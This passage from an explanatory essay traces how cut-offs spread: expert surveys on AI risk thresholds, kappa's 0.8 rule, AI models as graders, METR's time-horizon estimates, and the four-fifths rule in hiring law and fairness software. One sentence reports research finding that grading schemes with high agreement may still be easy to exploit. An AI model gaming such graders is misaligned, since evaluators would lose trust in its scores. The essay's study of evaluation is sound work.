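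A new expert who makes different mistakes can therefore add more information than several who make the usual ones. Three experts with independent errors provide nearly as much information as a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.3. Nobody can calculate *r* for experts on AI thresholds without knowing the right thresholds, so the formula shows why counting these experts is misleading but can't be used to work out how many independent opinions they represent. Agreement between people who grade AI systems' answers has a similar weakness, since two graders who share a mistake will agree.

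### When expert judgement deserves weight

Expert judgement still has value, and it deserves more weight when the experts form their opinions separately. To help with this, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion could avoid telling the second doctor what the first one said.

Experts also need a way to find out whether their past judgements were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out within a day, but someone who judges that models become dangerous above a certain amount of training compute may wait years to find out, or never find out.

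Structured expert judgement, the method behind Cooke's data, includes a test of how well the experts estimate. A typical panel has about 11 experts. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The experts also answer about 14 calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organisers already know or will learn later. If an expert's ranges are well judged, about nine in ten should contain the true value. The organisers can then give more weight to the experts who did better on these questions.

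In an earlier comparison of 49 panels, the average error was 2.2 times the true value when experts were weighted by performance and 3.8 times when they were weighted equally. A few wildly wrong forecasts inflated both averages, and Cooke warns that averages of such errors may never stabilise as more data come in, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. A stronger reason to trust performance weighting is that it also did better on questions the organisers had not used to set the weights.

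He also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which values were plausible tended to be more accurate than the rest of the panel if the panel was accurate overall, and less accurate if it was not. So a consensus is informative only if there is separate reason to think the panel is good. He advises finding better experts rather than more of them.

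AI experts could answer calibration questions too, for example by predicting how the next generation of models will score on a particular test. Their answers would show whose forecasts to trust, but not how much risk society should accept, because there is no outcome to check that judgement against. Some participants drew this distinction at a November 2024 meeting of AI experts held by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's summary (2025), they described the level of risk as something researchers can assess empirically, and tolerance of risk as a matter of values.

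### What experts said about justifying AI thresholds

Participants at that meeting also discussed early results from a survey of 166 experts by Schuett and colleagues. The survey, a joint project of the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Oxford University, was published in August 2025. Respondents agreed that thresholds should be justified but did not agree on how to justify them. In the survey, "justified" meant based on explicit arguments that systems above the threshold would pose severe risks. A threshold could meet that definition even if systems just below it were equally dangerous.

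About 130 experts rated each of the possible justifications below, where 1 means "somewhat agree" and 0 means "neither agree nor disagree".

| Possible basis | Kind of threshold | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) | Capability | 1.05 |
| Expert opinion | Risk | 0.63 |
| Uplift studies | Capability | 0.61 |
| Limits used in other industries | Risk | 0.61 |
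| Cost-benefit analysis | Risk | 0.59 |
| A limit on acceptable risk | Capability | 0.54 |
| Scaling laws | Compute | 0.31 |
| Risks that people accept in everyday life | Risk | −0.02 |

Only threat models averaged above 1. Threat models can help an evaluator decide which abilities to test, but an account of how someone might use a model to build a weapon does not by itself establish what test score should trigger safeguards. The experts also agreed, with an average of 1.06, that the lack of agreed threat models for many risks makes capability thresholds hard to set.

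The surveyed experts' support for borrowing limits from other industries was similarly qualified. They gave a higher rating, 0.82, to the statement that such limits might not apply to AI than to the borrowing itself. They also mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, which the survey described as asking a diverse set of experts how much risk they consider acceptable.

The respondents answered individually, and anonymously by default, which made it harder for them to copy one another, but they could still have read the same papers. Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants, who most often recommended Koessler and colleagues' work on risk thresholds, Heim and Koessler's paper on compute thresholds and Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds. Heim and Hooker both took part in the consultation. Heim and Markus Anderljung, first author of the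 2023 proposal that mentioned 10^26, are among the survey respondents who agreed to be named. This overlap is not improper, since any survey of a small field will include people who wrote its main papers, but it means that the 166 responses are not 166 separate investigations.

Opinions also differed by employer. Private-sector respondents slightly disagreed that compute thresholds should be used to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents agreed (0.79). A position supported by both groups would deserve more weight than one with as many supporters from a single group, because people from different groups are less likely to share the same interests and mistakes.

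The way a survey is written can also produce agreement. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported on an earlier GovAI survey of 51 experts, in which a majority supported all but one of 50 safety and governance practices for AI companies. When respondents approve of almost everything on a list, their approval of any one item is weak evidence of how it compares with the rest. The thresholds survey showed clearer differences between options. For example, respondents clearly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds, with an average response of −1.43.

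The survey did not explicitly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, or for which problems. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that its questions about compute and capability may have suggested that thresholds should focus on properties of the model rather than, for example, how people use it. Some respondents still raised doubts about thresholds in their written comments. Participants at the November 2024 meeting also wanted more thought about when thresholds are appropriate, and suggested that one such case might be where risk rises substantially above a certain value.

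In February 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together AI companies, researchers and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries at a summit in Paris. The OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes an emerging consensus among AI developers, who often set capability thresholds for the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. Participants warned against groupthink and against applying one standard to all three, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks from autonomy are newer. We can't tell from the list alone whether the companies reached it by separate analysis or by reading one another's policies.

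## Cut-offs inside AI evaluation: rater agreement, AI graders and time horizons

Evaluators also use thresholds to decide whether the people who labelled a set of answers agree closely enough, whether an AI model can replace those people as a grader, and whether a model succeeds at a task often enough to count as able to do it. Several of these thresholds began as remarks about one field's practice, or as choices that made something easier to measure.

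### Agreement beyond chance

To measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, a researcher may ask two people to label the same answers. If the two people often disagree, the labels may depend more on who assigned them than on what the chatbot wrote.

The percentage of answers on which two raters agree is a poor guide to their reliability, because people sometimes agree by luck. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, pointed out that two people who assign two equally common labels at random will agree half the time, and a quarter of the time with four labels. If both assign one of two labels 95% of the time, at random, they will agree on 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²).

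Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If P(A) is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then:

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 chatbot answers as harmful or harmless.

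| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "harmful" | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first chooses "harmful" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second chooses "harmful" | 5 | 5 |
| Both choose "harmless" | 45 | 85 |
| P(A) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(E) | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The raters disagreed about ten answers in each set, but kappa is much lower in the second. The lower value is reasonable, because they agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that either of them considered harmful. It also means a fixed cut-off for kappa is harder to meet when one label is rare. To reach 0.8 in the second set, the raters would have to cut their disagreements from ten to three.

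A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with labels that form a scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people agree on six of ten items and alpha is only 0.095. In another example, four observers label 12 items with values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. Alpha for the same ratings can therefore be above or below 0.8, depending on how the analyst interprets the values.

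### Words for kappa

Most readers don't know whether a kappa of 0.44 is high or low. Landis and Koch (1977) supplied a set of labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* so that they could describe different values consistently.

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
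| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0.00 | Poor |

Landis and Koch re-analysed a study in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients, or 48%. Chance would have produced 26% agreement, so kappa was about 0.30, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. For the 149 Winnipeg patients, kappa was 0.208, which falls between the top of "slight" (0.20) and the bottom of "fair" (0.21).

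Landis and Koch called their kappa bands "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as useful benchmarks for discussing one example in their paper. *Benchmarks for kappa*, a help page for Cambridge researchers on the CBU statistics Wiki, lists the bands without the warning or the example. It also labels a kappa of exactly zero "poor", whereas Landis and Koch used that label for values below zero.

In 1991 the statistician Douglas Altman adapted the bands, changing "substantial" to "good" and "almost perfect" to "very good". Unlike "substantial", which describes the amount of agreement, "good" suggests that there is enough. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching text on the University of York's website, gives both versions after cautioning that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

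### How 0.67 and 0.8 reached language technology

Researchers in language technology mostly adopted a stricter rule from content analysis, a branch of social science in which researchers sort the content of newspapers and other texts into categories.

Carletta's 1996 paper introduced the rule to dialogue researchers, who were then reporting agreement in at least four ways that were not comparable. Carletta proposed kappa as a common measure and summarised a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff to help readers interpret it. She wrote that content analysts generally regarded values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as allowing tentative conclusions.

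She qualified these figures with Krippendorff's view that the acceptable level depends entirely on what the researcher intends to do with the labels. She added that kappa values can be compared between studies only if the studies divide their material into similar units, and that dialogue may be inherently harder to label than newspaper articles. Krippendorff's figures were for alpha, and she applied them to kappa because the two statistics usually give similar values.

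Twelve years later, Reidsma and Carletta wrote in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that their field often treated 0.8 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off". They traced it to Krippendorff's observation that correlations between two hand-labelled variables tend to be insignificant if the labels' reliability is below 0.8. (Carletta's earlier account of Krippendorff's book gave the figure as 0.7.) The cut-off therefore had a reason behind it, but that reason concerned correlations, and language technologists mostly use labels for other purposes.

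This is a milder failure than the distortions Greenberg found in research on muscle disease. Carletta passed on the caveats accurately, but later users treated the number as a guarantee. Some of them also had support from their own projects, where they had found that only values above 0.8 gave labels of reasonable quality. Krippendorff later described 0.8 as a rather low standard. The manual for ATLAS.ti, a program for analysing texts and interviews, now offers a choice of 0.667, 0.800 or 0.900 as the smallest acceptable value of alpha, under *Sample Size and Decision Rules*.

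### A test of the 0.8 rule

Language technologists use labels mainly to train classifiers, programs that learn to assign the labels themselves. Reidsma and Carletta tested whether 0.8 is a suitable cut-off for that purpose. With real data nobody knows the correct labels for certain, so they used a simulation:

1. They generated 3,000 cases, each with one feature and one correct label out of five.
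2. They introduced errors into the labels to imitate a human rater, making 200 versions with kappa anywhere from 0 to 1.
3. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases with these faulty labels.
4. They tested it on the other 1,000 cases twice, first against the faulty labels, as a real project would have to, and then against the correct ones.

They varied how strongly the feature predicted the label, and they tried two kinds of error.

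When the errors were random, the network scored higher when tested against the correct labels than against the faulty ones. Random errors contain no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship even when kappa was very low. Testing it against the faulty labels counted some of its correct answers as wrong. A team that rejected such data because kappa was below 0.8 would lose useful material.

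In the second kind of error, the simulated rater overused the rarest label. The network learned to do the same, which raised its score when it was tested against the faulty labels. Below a certain kappa, it therefore appeared more accurate than it was. That threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly. When the relationship was strong or moderate, accuracy was overstated at kappa values that the field considered tolerable, and when it was weak, this could happen even above 0.8.

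Overusing a label is a realistic mistake. For example, "yeah" can express agreement or merely show that the listener is following, and a rater may habitually choose one interpretation. Real raters make both kinds of error, and the simulation can't show how common each is. Still, one realistic counterexample is enough to refute the belief that 0.8 guarantees good data. Reidsma and Carletta found the same pattern when they used alpha or changed the amount of data.

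They recommend looking at the disagreements themselves. If the raters' errors have no pattern, one rater's label in the disputed cases should not help predict the other's. A relationship between the labels is a warning that the errors may have a pattern, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the data are safe.

Low agreement can still be a serious problem. Reidsma and Carletta gave every case in their simulation a correct label, but real raters may disagree because a category such as "harmful" has no clear meaning. In that case, more data will not help a classifier learn the category.

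### AI models as graders

People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so evaluators often use an AI model as the grader. According to Epstein's *Thumb on the scale* (2026), Zheng and colleagues established this method in 2023 and found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time.

That figure is a raw percentage, and it is easy to confuse with a kappa of 0.8. If a grader picks the better of two answers and would agree with a person half the time by chance, 80% agreement is a kappa of only 0.6. That would be below the minimum content analysts set for even tentative conclusions.

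Later research reviewed by Epstein gives further reasons not to rely on an agreement rate alone. Thakur and colleagues showed in 2025 that graders with high percentage agreement can still award very different scores. In 2026 Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 recent papers on AI graders and showed that the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures, depending on unreported choices such as how to count ties, invalid answers and abstentions. A shared minimum agreement rate would mean little while evaluators calculate agreement so differently. Roy and colleagues found the same year that a grading scheme on which raters agree closely may still be easy to exploit.

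Epstein's own experiment measured how often AI graders agree with themselves. He used an exercise resembling a war game, in which scripted players propose actions and a referee sets the number a 20-sided die must reach for each action to succeed. He kept the die rolls the same each time, so only the referee could change an outcome. The experiment covered 378 actions across nine games.

Rerunning an AI referee changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number freely. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about three percentage points more than a repeat run did, but nine games are too few to confirm a difference that small. The referee's freedom therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Epstein thinks the usual method in AI evaluation, where a model reads a list of criteria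 and chooses a score, is closest to letting the referee set the number freely, but he has not yet tested this.

He also tried a panel of four AI judges. Compared with the rulebook alone, the panel changed 40 outcomes, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the total number of successes changed by only 8. An overall pass rate can therefore stay nearly the same while many individual verdicts change. This matters most when a conclusion depends on few verdicts, and one of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 verdicts.

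The experiment measured consistency, but a consistent grader can still be wrong. Epstein reports that a typical evaluation describes the model under test in detail and the grader in one sentence. He asks evaluators to publish their grading method, how often the grader gives different verdicts on the same input, and how many verdicts support each conclusion.

Some grading is also still too hard for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a November 2026 test in which models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. An agreement rate measured on simpler material might not hold for work like this.

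### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, the organisation behind that test, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It is best known for a graph of "time horizons", which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a human expert needs. The model is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

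The curve is a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* a number that sets how steeply success declines, it can take this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.81, and the formula gives the task length for any other success rate.

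| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the choice of success rate greatly affects how capable the model seems. The 50% is also an average, and success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

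METR says it does not report horizons at a much higher success rate, such as 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The original paper used about 170 in total. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could succeed on more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The half-minute in the table therefore comes only from the formula, and nobody has measured it.

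The note calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". Because the curve has only two parameters, METR can't estimate the 80% horizon separately from the rest of the curve. If a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model did no worse on short tasks. An outside re-analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

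METR mainly wanted to find out how fast horizons are growing. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so 50% works well as a convention for that purpose. But someone deciding what work to hand over to a model needs a different success threshold. According to the January note, some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### What METR said about its limits in 2026

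The estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ended.

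METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and estimated from the new set that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days under the old set. In February, METR reported that models had nearly exhausted the enlarged set as well. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's post on modelling assumptions (2026). From May, METR warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

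Horizons also depend on the type of work. According to the January note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that many of METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample. He argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

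METR accepts much of the criticism about realism, but the note's author stands by the trend because horizons have grown so much that a twofold error in any one of them barely affects the estimated growth rate. This is a good defence of the graph as a measure of past progress on such tasks, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether a particular model's horizon has reached a particular length.

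METR released a further update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

### From a reporting choice to a proposed limit

A LessWrong contributor has proposed halting AI development when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. The contributor considered OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement too permissive and impossible to measure. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The contributor calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and argues that what matters is committing to something concrete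 in advance.

The proposal gives a reason for setting the threshold at two months, but it takes the 50% success rate from METR, which chose it for measuring trends. The choice of success rate would have a large effect on the date of the halt. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would reach two months about two and a half doublings after the 50% horizon did. The proposal assumes that horizons double every three and a half months, so a halt based on the 80% horizon would come more than eight months later.

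It would also be hard to tell when a model had crossed the two-month threshold. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so two months is 334 hours, more than 20 times the length above which it called its measurements unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update may narrow this gap. But if the uncertainty stayed as large as it was for Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval would pass 334 hours about 13 months before the lower end did, and the independent body would have to decide which end counted.

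The meaning of a two-month horizon is unclear too. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, but the tasks behind METR's estimates did not. According to the January note, a three-year horizon could mean either that the model can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it can do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks that could distinguish between the two.

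## The four-fifths rule, from hiring law to fairness software

Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, federal agencies treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group of applicants at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. This 0.8 cut-off is unrelated to the one for rater agreement. It began as a way for officials who could not run statistical tests to decide which employers to investigate. Software developers have since built it into tools that check whether AI systems are fair, usually without the rule's exceptions.

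### How the rule works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this ban can cover a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. A minimum height requirement, for example, excludes more women than men, so an employer who sets one may have to show that the job requires it.

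The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, needed a way to tell when a difference between groups was large enough to pursue. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), issued jointly with four other federal bodies, sets out the steps:

1. For each group, divide the number of people selected by the number who applied.
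2. Find the group with the highest selection rate.
3. Divide every other group's rate by that one. The result is the group's impact ratio.
4. If a ratio is below 80%, the process usually has an "adverse impact" on that group.

The document gives this example:

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | (highest rate) | – |
| Black | 51% | 85% | no |
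| Hispanic | 48% | 80% | no |
| American Indian | 45% | 75% | yes |

An employer whose process has an adverse impact must either justify the process, normally with evidence that the test or requirement is related to job performance, or switch to a procedure without that impact. The agencies call gathering this evidence "validation". They did not publish comparable evidence for the 80% threshold that triggers this obligation.

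### A compromise in California

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% threshold, but according to a 2006 handbook for employers that they found, the rule came out of two compromises. Some drafters wanted the threshold at 70% and others at 90%, so they settled on 80%. Some also wanted a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed, but the commission's staff could not carry one out. The drafters therefore made the ratio a first step, and a process that passed it needed no significance test.

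The recollection was printed 34 years later, so it is weak evidence of what happened. If it is accurate, the threshold was the midpoint between the opinions of the people present, and groups favoring 60% and 90% would have set it at 75%.

By 1974, a federal office that monitored government contractors was using the rule to trigger further scrutiny. Four federal agencies adopted it in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. By one estimate, the EEOC was then facing up to 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, wanted to prioritize the most serious.

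In California, a process that failed the ratio went on to a significance test, but the federal agencies normally used the ratio alone and kept significance tests mainly for cases with large numbers of people. The EEOC wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition". The agencies also said that the rule did not tolerate up to 20% discrimination, because unlawful discrimination may exist whatever the ratio.

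### Three cases that the ratio gets wrong

The 1979 document includes exceptions because the ratio can mislead in several ways. The first and third cases below come from that document, and the second uses invented numbers.

| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Impact ratio | Result under the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few applicants | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 75% | adverse impact |
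| Many applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 83% | none |
| Rejection for an arrest record | 96% | 90% | 94% | none |

In the small case, an employer hired 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants. If it had hired one more black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies said they would not infer adverse impact from numbers like these without other evidence. That was reasonable, because if the employer had filled the 19 jobs at random, the black hiring rate would have been less than four-fifths of the white rate 44% of the time, and the white rate less than four-fifths of the black rate 32% of the time. The result would have passed the rule only if the employer had hired exactly four black applicants.

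The large case has the opposite problem. With 1,000 applicants in each group, hiring rates of 60% and 50% pass the rule, even though the second group gets 100 fewer jobs than it would at the first group's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 times. For this reason, the agencies said that differences too small to fail the rule could still count as adverse impact if they were both statistically and practically significant.

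In the arrest-record example, the result depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. The example assumes that a ban on applicants with arrest records would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, which easily pass the four-fifths rule. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, so the ratio of the rejection rates is only 40%. The agencies said they would treat this ban as having an adverse impact.

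A hiring step that accepts at least 80% of every group always passes the four-fifths rule, however uneven the rejection rates are. But when an employer selects a very small share of applicants, a step can fail because it selects 2% of one group and 3% of another.

### The case for a crude screen

The EEOC defended the ratio as practical and easy to administer. An official can calculate it from just the numbers of applicants and selections. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), an analysis in a management research series, describes the rule as intuitively appealing and simple to calculate, but finds many ambiguities in how people define and use it.

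The agencies also had a statistical argument. In small samples, significance tests often fail to detect differences that are large and real. Suppose an employer selects 20 of 40 men and 13 of 40 women. The impact ratio is 65%, so the rule flags the process. A significance test at the usual 5% level would not flag it, because chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. An agency that relied only on such tests would seldom question a small employer. The 5% level is also a convention, so an agency that replaced the ratio with a significance test would still be using a conventional threshold.

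Failing the rule did not prove discrimination either, since the employer could still justify its test. The agencies could also consider other evidence against an employer who passed. A rough threshold is easier to accept when it only triggers a closer look, but this one was demanding. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department has complained that a validation study had to meet between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation criteria, depending on its type. The agencies acknowledged in 1979 that many employers could not carry out such studies immediately, and let them switch to a procedure without adverse impact instead. A false alarm could therefore lead an employer to give up a sound test.

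The practical argument has weakened over time. Watkins and Chen point out that statistical software and training were scarce in 1978 and are now common. They report that the office responsible for federal contractors no longer mentioned the rule in its compliance manual. The argument is weakest for fairness software, because a program that can calculate an impact ratio can run a significance test just as easily.

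### From a screen to a definition

In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues published a paper on finding and removing disparate impact in data. It gave computer scientists a formula. If a decision has a good outcome, such as being hired, then the data have disparate impact when:

(share of the minority group with the good outcome) / (share of the majority group with the good outcome) ≤ 0.8

This resembles the federal rule, but several conditions have gone.

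| | Federal agencies' rule | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment | Any yes-or-no decision |
| Comparison group | The group with the highest rate | The majority group |
| Ratio of exactly 80% | Passes | Fails |
| Few people | Agencies disregard differences that chance could explain | No exception |
| Many people | Smaller differences can count | No exception |
| Meaning of a failure | The employer should justify its process | The data have disparate impact |

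Changing the comparison group can change the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority group, 60% of a second group and 45% of a third. The third group's rate is 75% of the highest rate, which fails, but 90% of the majority's rate, which passes. In the EEOC's example, the Hispanic applicants, whose ratio is exactly 80%, would pass under the federal rule and fail under the formula.

Feldman and colleagues said they used the four-fifths value for "notational convenience only", as Watkins and Chen acknowledge. As with Carletta's account of 0.8 for rater agreement, the caveat was in the original paper, but later users could easily miss it.

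In an earlier version of the same paper, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) examined seven fairness toolkits, which are software packages that measure whether a model treats groups differently. The suggested threshold was 80% in six of them. Four of the seven were free and had public download counts, which Watkins and colleagues recorded in February 2022.

| Free toolkit | Downloads | Suggests 80%? |
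|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 391,898 | no |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 178,736 | yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | yes, for several measures |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,159 | yes |

According to the paper, people had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times, but more than half of those downloads were of Fairlearn, which sets no threshold. The three free packages that suggest 80% had 283,645 downloads in total. Even this number is weak evidence of how many people used the threshold, since one user can download a package many times and never run the relevant function. The other three toolkits, from Salesforce, FairPlay AI and H2O.ai, were commercial products without public download counts.

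Some of the documentation made the legal mistake outright. Audit-AI's introduction described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", though the EEOC had said in 1979 that it was no such thing. An Aequitas example said that any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 "will be deemed fair". (The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so that the result is the same whichever group goes on top.)

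Watkins and colleagues object that these tools treat one part of a legal inquiry as the whole. To establish disparate impact in court, a plaintiff must choose a suitable population for comparison. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, for instance, this might be women in Brooklyn or women in all of New York City, and the choice can decide the case. The plaintiff then needs a statistical test that suits the facts and evidence that the employer's policy caused the difference. The employer can reply that the business needs the policy, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Calculating a ratio from a dataset includes none of these steps. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and in 2021 a federal court in Iowa decided that an employer could not defeat a claim merely by satisfying the rule.

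A user who relies on the software can therefore trust an unlawful process that passes or abandon a lawful one that fails. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Watkins and Chen say that they have no data on how the toolkits affect communities, and that it is hard to establish how much the 2015 paper contributed to the spread of the 0.8 threshold.

### How a default reaches lending and housing

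Software makes it easier to apply a rule outside the field it was written for. An official who applied the Uniform Guidelines to a mortgage lender would notice that the document concerns employment, but a function that computes the four-fifths rule runs on any data with a column of decisions and a column of groups. Other software defaults spread in the same way.

Watkins and colleagues describe an IBM tutorial that applied the 80% line to data on medical spending, and a FairPlay AI product that sorted counties' mortgage-lending ratios into bands below 80%, between 80% and 90%, and above 90%. They also cite a blog post from H2O.ai that introduced the rule just after mentioning discrimination in hiring, housing and public policy in general, though a technical paper on the company's methods had called the threshold's relevance to other measures of fairness doubtful. Federal fair-lending regulations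 do not mention the four-fifths rule when they discuss disparate impact. The Justice Department's manual on discrimination in federally funded programmes warned that the rule doesn't suit every kind of disparity, even in employment.

The four-fifths rule can give misleading results outside hiring. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 85% of another has a ratio of 89%, which passes, even though it refuses the second group three times as often. Aequitas also applied the 80% line to error rates, such as the share of harmless cases that a model wrongly flags. On that measure, rates of 1% and 1.3% would fail, while 40% and 49% would pass, although the second pair involves far more mistakes and a far larger gap between groups.

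People sometimes use the four-fifths threshold even when a fairness toolkit leaves it out. One data scientist looked for a suggested value in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

Moving the rule into software also changes when people use it. Raghavan and Kim observe in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule* that the legal test is applied to an existing process, to decide whether it deserves more scrutiny. Developers use the ratio as a target while they build a model, which gives them an incentive to reach it in whatever way is easiest. Suppose a model selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, a ratio of 75%. The developer could look for the cause of the gap and find that the model relies on something irrelevant to the job. But the ratio would also rise to 80% if the model selected three more people from the second group at random.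 Rejecting four more from the first group would raise it to just over 80% without helping anyone.

### Impact ratios without a pass mark in New York

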